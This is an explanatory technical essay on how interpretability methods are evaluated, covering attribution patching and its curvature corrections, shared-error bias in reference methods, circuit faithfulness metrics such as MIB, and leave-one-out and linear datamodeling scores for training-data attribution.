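Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to answer questions about what happens inside a language model in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. The model being explained stays unchanged, and the explainer may be a fine-tuned copy of it or a different model. The paper calls all its labels ground truth, but they come from two kinds of source.

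Some labels record the result of an intervention. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions ending in a hint such as "Hint: A", then removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They also used activation patching on facts such as "Paris is the capital of", inserting activations from the same sentence about Rome and recording the new prediction. The explainer had to predict these results. The table gives the percentage of cases where it correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

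| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

These labels correctly record what the model did, so a high score means the explainer can predict the result of that experiment. The experiment may still be unusual, since the patching covered a quarter of the layers at once and inserted the same averaged activation into each. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about the role of any single layer.

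Other labels come from another interpretability method and describe features that a sparse autoencoder found in Llama-3.1-8B. For example, a feature that activates on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might be labeled "city names". The labels came from Neuronpedia, an online reference, where a language model wrote each one after seeing texts that activate the feature. Llama was trained to describe its own features, and a second language model judged how closely its descriptions matched these labels. Llama scored 76 out of 100.

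Li and colleagues read 100 answers that had scored zero to find out why. Only about 27 percent were clear mistakes by the explainer. In 43.5 percent of cases the label was wrong or vague, and in 11 percent the judge had wrongly graded a good answer. The remaining 18 percent or so concerned features that activate too rarely to describe well. In one case of a wrong label, the feature responds to phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but got no credit because the label was "technical terms related to computation".

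Li and colleagues also used a score that depends less on the labels. Another language model, the *simulator*, uses a description to predict where in a text the feature will activate. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, multiplied by 100. The trained explainer scored 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 scored by the Neuronpedia labels it was trained on. Comparing the explainer's descriptions with the labels could not show this improvement, because the labels would score 100 by definition.

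The simulator isn't fully independent either, because Li and colleagues trained it on Neuronpedia labels. It may have learned the labels' usual wording and so do better with descriptions phrased the same way. That wouldn't explain why the explainer beat the labels, since both would benefit, but it might inflate the explainer's lead over an untrained Llama, which scored 36.4 and had no exposure to Neuronpedia's style.

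Even a perfect simulator score would measure only how well we can predict when a feature activates. A feature can activate reliably on city names yet have no effect on the next word, and we would have to intervene on the feature to find that out.

### How a shared error reverses a ranking

The following example is invented and comes from none of these studies. Let T be the true effect of a unit, varying from one unit to the next. Let S be a mistake that several methods make together, for instance because they all use the same poor baseline. An evaluator takes one of these methods as the reference R and uses it to compare methods A and B:

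R = T + S + noise

A = T + S + noise

B = T + noise

T, S and the three noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A and R share T and S, so their covariance is 2. Each has variance 3, so their correlation is 2/3. B and R share only T, so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 3). The last column uses a different reference, T + noise, whose noise is independent of everything else.

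| | Correlation with the truth T | Correlation with R | Correlation with an independent noisy reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.577 | 0.667 | 0.408 |
| Method B | 0.707 | 0.408 | 0.500 |

Method B is closer to the truth than method A, but A scores much higher against R. The independent reference is also noisy, which lowers both correlations, but B still scores higher than A against it.

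Even a small shared error causes the reversal. If S has variance s instead of 1, A's correlation with the truth is 1/√(2 + s), and its correlation with R is (1 + s)/(2 + s). For any s above zero, A scores higher than B even though B is the better method. As s grows, A's correlation with the truth approaches 0 while its correlation with R approaches 1.

Averaging several methods into a consensus doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, because their separate noise terms cancel but S remains. With a very large number of such methods in the average, A would correlate 0.816 with the consensus and B 0.500, so A's lead would be larger than before. Real errors may not be additive or independent of the true effects, and the size of the distortion will vary. But the same pattern appears when Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are used as references. They rank different methods first, and each favours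 the method it was built on.

Medical researchers call a version of this problem *incorporation bias*, which arises when the test under study forms part of the diagnosis used to judge it. Suppose doctors record a patient as ill whenever either a blood test or a scan is positive. The study can then never count a false positive for the blood test, because a positive result makes the patient count as ill. Even if the test wrongly flags 20 of 100 healthy people, the study will report no false positives. The shared error in the attribution example is harder to see, because method A contributes nothing to R and the two only have to make the same mistake.

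### A probe in place of the language model

The reference can be a real measurement of the wrong model. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, SHAP explains a sentiment probe, but the measured effects are changes in GPT-2 Small's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

The study compared three attribution methods on a probe that was itself a small neural network. The three agreed moderately to strongly about which of 116 features were important, with Spearman correlations of 0.42, 0.62 and 0.80 between pairs. They agreed much less with the measured effects:

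| Method | Correlation with the sizes of the effects | Correlation with signs included |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

None of the correlations in the last column was distinguishable from zero. Someone who had only the three sets of scores might have mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

The study computed exact SHAP values for a linear probe, so approximation error can't explain the poor match there. Four of the eight tests on this probe remained significant after correction for multiple testing, but three of the four are the same correlation, because integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same values as SHAP here. When the researchers drew ten random samples of 20 features instead of using all 116, none of the correlations passed the correction across all the draws.

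The linear probe also suggests how much of the mismatch comes from the stand-in itself. Raising a feature's activation by a fixed amount changes the probe's log-odds by exactly the feature's weight times that amount. The weights therefore exactly predict the relative effects of such changes on the probe, yet their signed correlation with the effects on GPT-2 was only 0.410. The researchers scaled each change to the feature's usual activation, which makes the comparison slightly less exact. Even so, much of the shortfall is probably because the probe and GPT-2's choice between two words depend on different features.

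Another part came from a mismatch in token position. The SHAP values describe the last token of a sentence. SHAP's correlation with the sizes of the effects on the neural-network probe's features was 0.279 when the researchers changed a feature only at that token, but 0.210 when they changed it at every token. Measuring effects on the probe as well as on GPT-2 would help separate the remaining causes. The probe is a poor stand-in if an attribution predicts the probe's response but not GPT-2's, and the attribution is at fault if it predicts neither.

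The researchers also made 200 pairs of sentences that differ by a known edit. In half, they deleted the only sentiment word, and in the other half they added "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence. They then tested how well attributions picked out the features whose activation had changed. SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.792 for additions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing. According to the study, this is because a deletion changes many features slightly. It may also be that the features for the missing word are inactive in the shortened sentence, so an attribution of that sentence gives them little credit.

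This test would have been circular if the researchers had used the original sentence as SHAP's reference sample. Each score would then have been proportional to the change in the feature's activation. Because the test measures how well SHAP identifies which activations changed, SHAP's input would have contained the answer. The researchers used the ordinary training sample instead.

### Attribution graphs and the original model

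Researchers at Anthropic faced the same gap between a stand-in and the model when they introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025. These diagrams show how features inside a language model influence one another and the next token. The researchers compute them on a *replacement model*, which substitutes more interpretable features for the original's MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately). For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed and add correction terms that make the replacement's output equal the original's.

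The correction terms guarantee that the two models' outputs match, so matching outputs are no evidence that the models reach the answer in the same way. The researchers therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether it responded as the graph predicted. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model made Austin less likely, and replacing them with California features led the model to answer Sacramento.

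The original model could have failed to respond to these edits, so its response is much better evidence than the replacement model's response to the same edits would have been. But the replacement model's features define both the edits and the graph. The result shows that these directions in the original model's activations affect which capital it names. It is weaker evidence for each arrow in the graph, since several graphs with the same features could predict the same change. Like Jain and Wallace's gradients, the graph also leaves out any influence that works by changing where the model attends, because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed when they compute it.

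## How well do gradient estimates predict the effect of changing internal components?

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, so measuring the effects of all 14,336 neurons in one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B takes 14,336 runs per prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates all of these effects at once from the gradient, using two ordinary runs and one backward pass regardless of the number of components.

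Let a be a component's activation on one input and a + δ its activation on another. The effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

which is the measured effect e_j with its sign reversed. If M is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

Δ = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Here ∇M is the gradient at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term, so its leading error is ½δᵀHδ, which comes from the output's curvature in the direction of the patch. The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

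The table illustrates this with the curve f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), starting at x = 0. It compares the true change with three estimates: the gradient estimate alone, the gradient estimate plus one curvature term, and the sum of five smaller steps that each include their own curvature term.

| Change in x | True effect | Gradient estimate | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
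| 0.1 | 0.393 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 5.000 | −7.500 | 0.786 |

The correction removes most of the error for the small change. For the large change, the gradient overestimates the effect fivefold, and a single correction makes the estimate worse and gives it the wrong sign.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to *edges*, the connections through which one component passes information to another. They also note that the estimate fails completely when M measures how far the output has moved from the original. M is then at its minimum before any patch, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

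On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, they compared the estimates with the measured effects of patching each edge. The fit was poor (R² = 0.27). The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which they infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. I doubt this inference, because when points scatter widely, the best-fit line is shallow whichever variable one predicts from the other. The slopes of the two least-squares lines multiply to R², so the other line would have a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, and the same reasoning would then imply that the estimates are half as large as the effects. Better evidence of overestimation comes from the outliers, where they patched an edge gradually and saw the output level off.

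The accuracy of the estimates also depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots. The Spearman correlation was 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5. For π0.5, the largest positive estimate was for a type of input change whose measured effect was negative.

### Correcting for curvature

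Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the missing curvature term to the estimate. The full matrix H is far too large to write down, but the correction needs only the number δᵀHδ. To get it, they compute the gradient g, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result. This gives Hδ, a *Hessian-vector product*, whose dot product with δ is δᵀHδ.

Earlier corrections used only the curvature at the component itself, such as the curvature of a neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04), because most of the curvature comes from the later layers that the patched value passes through. Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750 percent.

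The correction was tested on 14 combinations of model and task. In the name task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In the fact task, it completes a factual statement. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of the measured effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
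|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

A single correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was Pythia-410M on names, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot, as in the second row of the toy example.

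Curvature doesn't explain the errors on the fact task. Adding up the gradient along the whole path from a to a + δ gives exactly M(a + δ) − M(a), so the errors in the last two columns should approach zero as the steps get smaller. On facts, however, the two methods have nearly the same large error. On names with Pythia-410M, increasing integrated gradients from 10 to about 40 backward passes per component left the error at 18.8 percent, slightly higher than before. The remaining error must have another cause, perhaps some difference between the patch that Zhang and Wang measured and the path along which they computed the gradients, or a loss of numerical precision.

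They also turn the curvature term into a warning sign, the *reliability score*:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

The reliability score is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate, which is 0.25 for the small change in the toy example and 2.5 for the large one. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components. These included 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

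Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the flagged components, and report that on GPT-2 this kept 97 percent of the improvement with 28 percent of the computation. The source of this saving is unclear, because the score contains δᵀHδ, so computing a component's score already gives its correction. Their method would save computation if the scores came from earlier prompts, or if flagged components then received the multi-step correction.

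Correcting the estimate may take more compute than measuring the effect directly. Zhang and Wang report that the correction needs separate backward passes for each component. An exact patch needs one forward pass for each component, which usually takes less compute than a backward pass, and it has no approximation error. Zhang and Wang compare the correction's compute requirements with those of other approximations, such as integrated gradients.

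### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP spends its compute on exact patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt the errors of most estimates have the same sign. If most estimates are too low by about the same amount, a small sample is enough to find that amount, and adding it to all the others improves most of them. The method has five steps:

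1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a small sample evenly from the groups.
3. Patch the sampled components exactly and take the median error of their estimates.
4. Add that median to the estimates of all components that remain unmeasured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

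With 256 exact patches per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the average error was lower than that of a method that uses the same running time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. It was 17 percent lower on the name task, 20 percent lower on subject-verb agreement and 26 percent lower on facts. This is the right baseline because any method that patches some components exactly has zero error on them.

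The representative sample was essential. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates, which they would have measured anyway. This nearly doubled the error on names and on subject-verb agreement, because the errors of large estimates poorly predict the errors of small ones.

Both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement is mostly in the estimates of the many small effects. This helps when the whole set of effects is needed, but makes hardly any difference to a shortlist of the top neurons.

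Errors also tend to recur for the same component across prompts. Zhang and colleagues used each component's average error on earlier prompts to correct its estimates on new prompts, without running exact patches on the new ones. On the fact task, this reduced the error in each component's estimated average effect by 75 to 79 percent on two Qwen models. On the name task, it raised the error for one of these models by 52 percent. They attribute the increase to biased sampling, since they had measured components mainly on prompts where the estimated effect was large.

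### Matching the estimate to the intervention

All of these corrections assume that the estimate and the measurement concern the same patch. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested what happens when they don't, using a network small enough to measure every connection. The network, flyvis, models the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. It has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, wired according to a map of the real brain, and researchers trained it to estimate the direction and speed of motion in films. All the connections from one type of neuron to another share a single strength. There are 604 of these classes, called connections from here on.

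Dhawan removed each of the 604 connections in turn in ten trained versions of the network. The first of two behaviours was the response to ordinary moving stripes. In the second, the light and dark stripes swap as they move, and the network reports motion in the opposite direction. Three replacement rules supplied three references:

- *Zero*: the connection carries no current.
- *Held-out mean*: the connection carries its average current from six other films, in which the stripes move in other directions.
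- *Counterfactual*: the connection carries, frame by frame, its current from the other behaviour.

Dhawan repeated every measurement three times. The 20 connections with the largest effects were the same each time, and the lowest correlation between repeats was 0.982, so noise in the reference can't explain large disagreements.

For an intervention that sets a connection to zero, first-order edge attribution patching multiplies the strength w of the connection by the rate at which the output changes with w. For the other two rules, Dhawan subtracted a second term for the current r that takes the connection's place:

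score = w · ∂M/∂w − ∇ₓM · r

where ∇ₓM is the sensitivity of the output to extra current.

Suppose the output is the sum of two currents. Connection A carries 5 in every film, while connection B carries 2 in the test film but averages 0 in the held-out films. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 5, and setting B to zero lowers it by 2. Replacing each current with its held-out mean instead lowers the output by 0 for A and 2 for B, so B now has the larger effect. The score built for zeroing is still 5 for A and 2 for B, but the rebuilt score correctly gives 5 − 5 = 0 for A and 2 − 0 = 2 for B.

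The table compares this method with integrated gradients. AUROC and precision measure how well the scores identify the 20 connections with the largest measured effects.

| Method | Built for | Tested against | Spearman, ordinary motion | Spearman, reversed motion | AUROC | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
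| Attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Attribution patching | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| Attribution patching | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
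| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

Attribution patching designed to estimate the effects of zeroing components had a Spearman correlation of only 0.126, averaged over both behaviours, with the effects of replacing them with held-out means. When Dhawan adapted the method to mean replacement, the correlation rose to 0.872. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might have concluded that gradients are useless in this network.

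The correlation also rose among the 100 connections with the largest measured effects, from 0.132 to 0.783. The mismatch therefore distorts the order of the large effects as well as the many small ones.

AUROC moved much less, from 0.933 to 0.970, but this change cuts the average number of less important connections ranked above a top-20 connection from about 39 to about 18. Dhawan concludes that attributions find the important connections whatever replacement they were built for. This is true for a long shortlist, but the reference top 20 depends on the replacement rule, and on average only five to seven connections are in it under all three rules.

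Integrated gradients had a lower rank correlation than the simpler method in every test labelled as matched. Its path changes all 604 connections together, whereas the reference changes one at a time. The matched tests therefore use the same replacement as the reference but a different intervention.

I don't think it is circular for the rebuilt scores to use the same replacement current as the reference, as long as the claim is only about predicting that replacement's effect. The current r is part of the target quantity, and the scores could still have failed, as integrated gradients did on reversed motion under the counterfactual rule. The agreement is not evidence that the six films are the right source of replacement values, because the scores and the reference both rely on that choice.

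### Averages that contain the answer

Dhawan also tried a fourth replacement, the connection's average current during the film used in the test. This removes the current's variation over time but keeps information about which way the stripes are moving. A connection from a neuron that responds to rightward motion carries more current on average when the stripes move right, so the rest of the network still receives a signal that depends on their direction.

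The leak was moderate for single connections, where the references from the same-film average and the held-out mean shared about 16 of their top 20. The leak became severe when Dhawan replaced most of the network at once. A search for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's behaviour seemed to succeed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But in 13 of those 16, no path led from the light-sensitive cells to the part of the network that signals motion, so the information about the film must have come from the replacement values.

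The leak also made the attribution methods appear to miss inhibitory connections disproportionately. With the same-film average as the reference, 56 to 63 percent of the important connections they missed were inhibitory. With matched attributions and the held-out mean, the share was 44 to 50 percent, close to the 43 to 46 percent among all important connections.

### From single effects to circuits

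A circuit is supposed to carry out a task by itself. Hanna et al. (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit *faithful* if one can ablate every edge outside it without changing the model's behaviour on the task. Because this involves ablating many edges at once, accurate estimates of each edge's individual effect may not be enough to show that a circuit is faithful.

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan tested rankings of connections by keeping only the top-ranked ones and setting all others to zero. The reduced network had to reproduce the full network's response to at least six of eight films, with the direction within 45 degrees and the magnitude between half and double the original. Ranking connections by their true individual effects needed a median of 320 of the 604 connections. Integrated gradients also needed 320, and attribution patching needed all 604. A direct search for a set that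 met the same criterion found none with 60 connections or fewer in any of the ten networks.

When attributions are judged against the effects of single removals, none can do better than match the true effects, and even the true effects didn't yield a small circuit. Two possible reasons are redundancy and that zeroing hundreds of connections puts the rest of the network in a state that no single removal produces.

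The test also depends on the upper limit on magnitude. An earlier criterion required only more than 80 percent of the original output, and under it the search found sets of two to eight connections. But some highly ranked sets produced more than three times the original output, and the sets reproduced at most two of the eight films.

The circuit also varies between networks trained on the same task. T4 and T5 are the fly's main motion-sensitive neuron types. With them silenced, 40 of the 50 trained networks reproduced at most two of the eight films, but two networks still reproduced six. In another experiment, Dhawan looked for small sets of neuron types that preserve the direction tuning of T4 and T5, and found them in 25 of the 50 networks. For six of these successes, Dhawan also required the responses to be roughly the right size, and only two still passed.

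### Scoring circuits of every size

For language models, researchers usually express circuit faithfulness as a ratio:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong answer, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The ratio has the same form as the retention measure for text and can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a value of 3.48 for one circuit, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that lower m.

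Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find circuits, avoid choosing one circuit size. They compute f for circuits with between 0.1 and 100 percent of the edges and summarise the curve in two ways. If k is the share of edges in the circuit,

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is best. Circuits with f = 1 at every size score 1 on CPR and 0 on CMD. If f is instead 2 for all circuits with up to half of the edges and 1 for larger ones, CPR rises to 1.5 and CMD to 0.5, so the second method wins on one score and loses on the other.

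Based on published results, the benchmark appears to use different circuits for the two measures. On the name task with GPT-2, one version of attribution patching has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 1.85. If f averages 1.85, its average distance from 1 must be at least 0.85, so the two results can't come from the same set of circuits. Presumably the CPR circuits use the edges with the highest signed scores, and the CMD circuits use the edges with the largest absolute scores.

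Both measures also weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with fewer than a tenth of the edges cover only a tenth of the range, even though researchers most want to find these small circuits.

### What wins on MIB

Mueller and colleagues compared methods on four language models and four tasks: names, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Exact patching of every edge was feasible for only three model-task combinations. The table lists the CMD for those three and the replacement rule each method used to find its circuits. *Uniform gradient sampling* trains a mask that determines which edges to keep.

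| Method | Replacement | GPT-2, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, names | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | None | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | Counterfactual | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Attribution patching | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
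| With integrated gradients over activations | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did best for GPT-2 but fell far behind its gradient approximations for Qwen2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of ablating edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of ablating many together. *FlyHack* supports the second reason, because its individual effects were exact and it still needed half the network. But the gradient methods also score edges one at a time, so this doesn't explain why they did better. The smaller number of examples may explain much of the gap.

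The choice of replacement values had a large effect. Attribution patching had a better CMD with counterfactual values than with averages in all 11 combinations of language model and task. The benchmark also ablates everything outside the circuit with counterfactual values, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected the advantage because of this similarity. The counterfactual version is therefore the better choice for predicting the effects of counterfactual ablation. The comparison can't show that it finds the model's mechanism more reliably, and the version with averages did slightly better on MIB's one model with a known circuit.

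*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public competition in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits, all scored with counterfactual ablation. One team averaged the edge scores of several methods. This raised the CPR on names with GPT-2 to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs, while the CMD stayed at 0.03.

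Another team resampled the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This method did well on CMD in most cases, but it scored 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, worse than ordinary attribution patching at 0.09. A third team traced whole paths through the network instead of single edges, and its method's CMD on the names task was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen2.5. Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the metric.

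### How the ablation changes a circuit's score

The score of a fixed circuit also depends on how one removes, or ablates, the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could change the scores of published circuits considerably. They argue that the ablation helps define the task. For example, if the replacement values come from a sentence containing another name, the circuit only has to favour the right name over that one. If they come from unrelated text, the circuit may also have to work out that the next word should be a name.

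The researchers' online summary, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, gives details for the best-known circuit, which performs the name task in GPT-2. Its discoverers reported a score of 87 percent. The score rose when activations were averaged over more prompts, and Miller and colleagues could reproduce 87 percent only by averaging over about four. They suspect that an average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. The score was also higher for sentences that name the giver first than for those that name the recipient first.

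Changing the ablation can change which circuit is found, as well as its score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the data samples, the intervention and the rule for discarding edges, and found many different circuits for this task in GPT-2.

Averaging over prompts can also hide failures on individual ones. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. It found that the name circuit and the Python documentation circuit failed to behave like the full model on some ordinary examples of their own tasks.

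A search that optimises a circuit score can also raise the score by exploiting the ablation. A commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that one can get almost any result from a very small circuit by ablating important components whose effects cancel. If one component adds 2 to the output and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though the model was using both. The commenter suggests ablating components partially and at random, so that their effects no longer cancel exactly. The commenter suspects this problem from similar pruning experiments and has not measured it here, but it is easy to test by ablating the omitted components in different random groups.

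### Several meanings of "faithful"

Syed and colleagues test how "faithful" attribution patching's approximations are by comparing them with activation patching. Mueller and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it reproduces the model's output. In other work, a faithful explanation is one that reflects what the model does.

Using one word for all of these meanings makes it easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Exact patching is perfectly "faithful" in the first sense, because its estimates are the measured effects, yet its circuits for Qwen2.5 were far worse than those from approximations. Conversely, Syed and colleagues' estimates fitted the measured effects poorly, but on two of three tasks they were better than an established algorithm based on activation patching at recovering circuits that people had worked out by hand. Comparing circuits with reference circuits also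 gives little evidence of whether they work. Hanna et al. found that two methods' circuits overlapped about equally with reference circuits, although one method's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the meanings and state that a low error on single effects does not imply a faithful circuit.

Calling scores "faithful" also hides the choice of intervention. In *FlyHack*, the scores built for zeroing predicted the effects of zeroing well and those of held-out-mean replacement badly, so calling them faithful or unfaithful would be meaningless without naming the replacement. "Accurate for zeroing single connections" is clumsier, but it makes clear that the result doesn't apply when the connections carry average currents.

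## How is the truth obtained for training data?

An experimenter can switch off an attention head and rerun the model in seconds, but removing a training example requires training the model again without it, a procedure called *leave-one-out retraining*.

### Why the effect of one example is hard to measure

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the *seed* fixes these random choices. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that removing a single example usually has a tiny effect, which the variation between seeds often hides.

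Averaging over seeds reduces the noise between training runs, but slowly. If the output varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and an experimenter averages R models trained with the example and R trained without it, the difference has a standard error of σ√(2/R). An effect of size d is twice its standard error when R is 8(σ/d)². This requires 800 models on each side for an effect one tenth the size of σ, and 80,000 for an effect one hundredth the size.

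Averaging over many training seeds can still reveal the effect of removing data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network on tabular data about concrete and compared the predicted average output after each removal with the measured average. The correlation approached 90 percent once the averages covered hundreds of seeds.

Pairing the runs cancels some of the random variation in the difference between the full and reduced models. *LoRIF* (2026) did this by giving both models the same starting weights and the same order of examples. Even so, checking 50 of the 1,024 text sequences used to train a small GPT-2 model took 2,550 training runs, with one full model and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 seeds. Checking every sequence would have taken 51,250 runs.

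A faster alternative is to take the trained model and train it further without the example. But if the model had not yet converged, much of the measured change may come from the extra training rather than the missing example.

### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once has a much larger effect. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used this to define the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, which has become the standard test for training-data attribution. It works as follows:

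1. Choose a query, meaning the input whose output the attributions explain, and an output measure.
2. Draw M random subsets of the training data, each with the same share α of the examples, often half.
3. Train a model on each subset, preferably with several seeds, and average the outputs for the query.
4. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
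5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the M predictions and the M outputs.
6. Repeat for other queries and average the correlations.

Take four training examples with scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1, and all six subsets of two (the outputs are invented).

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 1.9 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1.2 |
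| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The scores put the third and fourth subsets in the wrong order and get the rest right, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943.

Researchers can reuse the same retrained models for every query and attribution method. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are enough, because the average over many queries settles quickly.

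### What the evaluator chooses

The subset size affects which effect is measured, as well as how noisy the measurement is. Suppose the training data contain two copies of a review, and the output is 1 if the model saw at least one of them. Removing one copy from the full data changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives each copy 0. In a random half of the data, adding one copy matters only when the other is absent, which happens about half the time, so its average effect is about 0.5. With subsets of 90 percent, it is about 0.1. A method that scores both copies 0 is therefore right about single deletions from the full data but underestimates the average effect in random halves. When each subset lacks just one example, the LDS tests leave-one-out effects, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that scores dropped significantly in this case. Noise probably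 explains much of the drop.

Evaluators of classifiers usually measure the output as the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than the probability p. When p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, it changes by only 0.009, but the log-odds rise from 4.6 to 6.9. For language models, a common output measure is the negative loss on a document.

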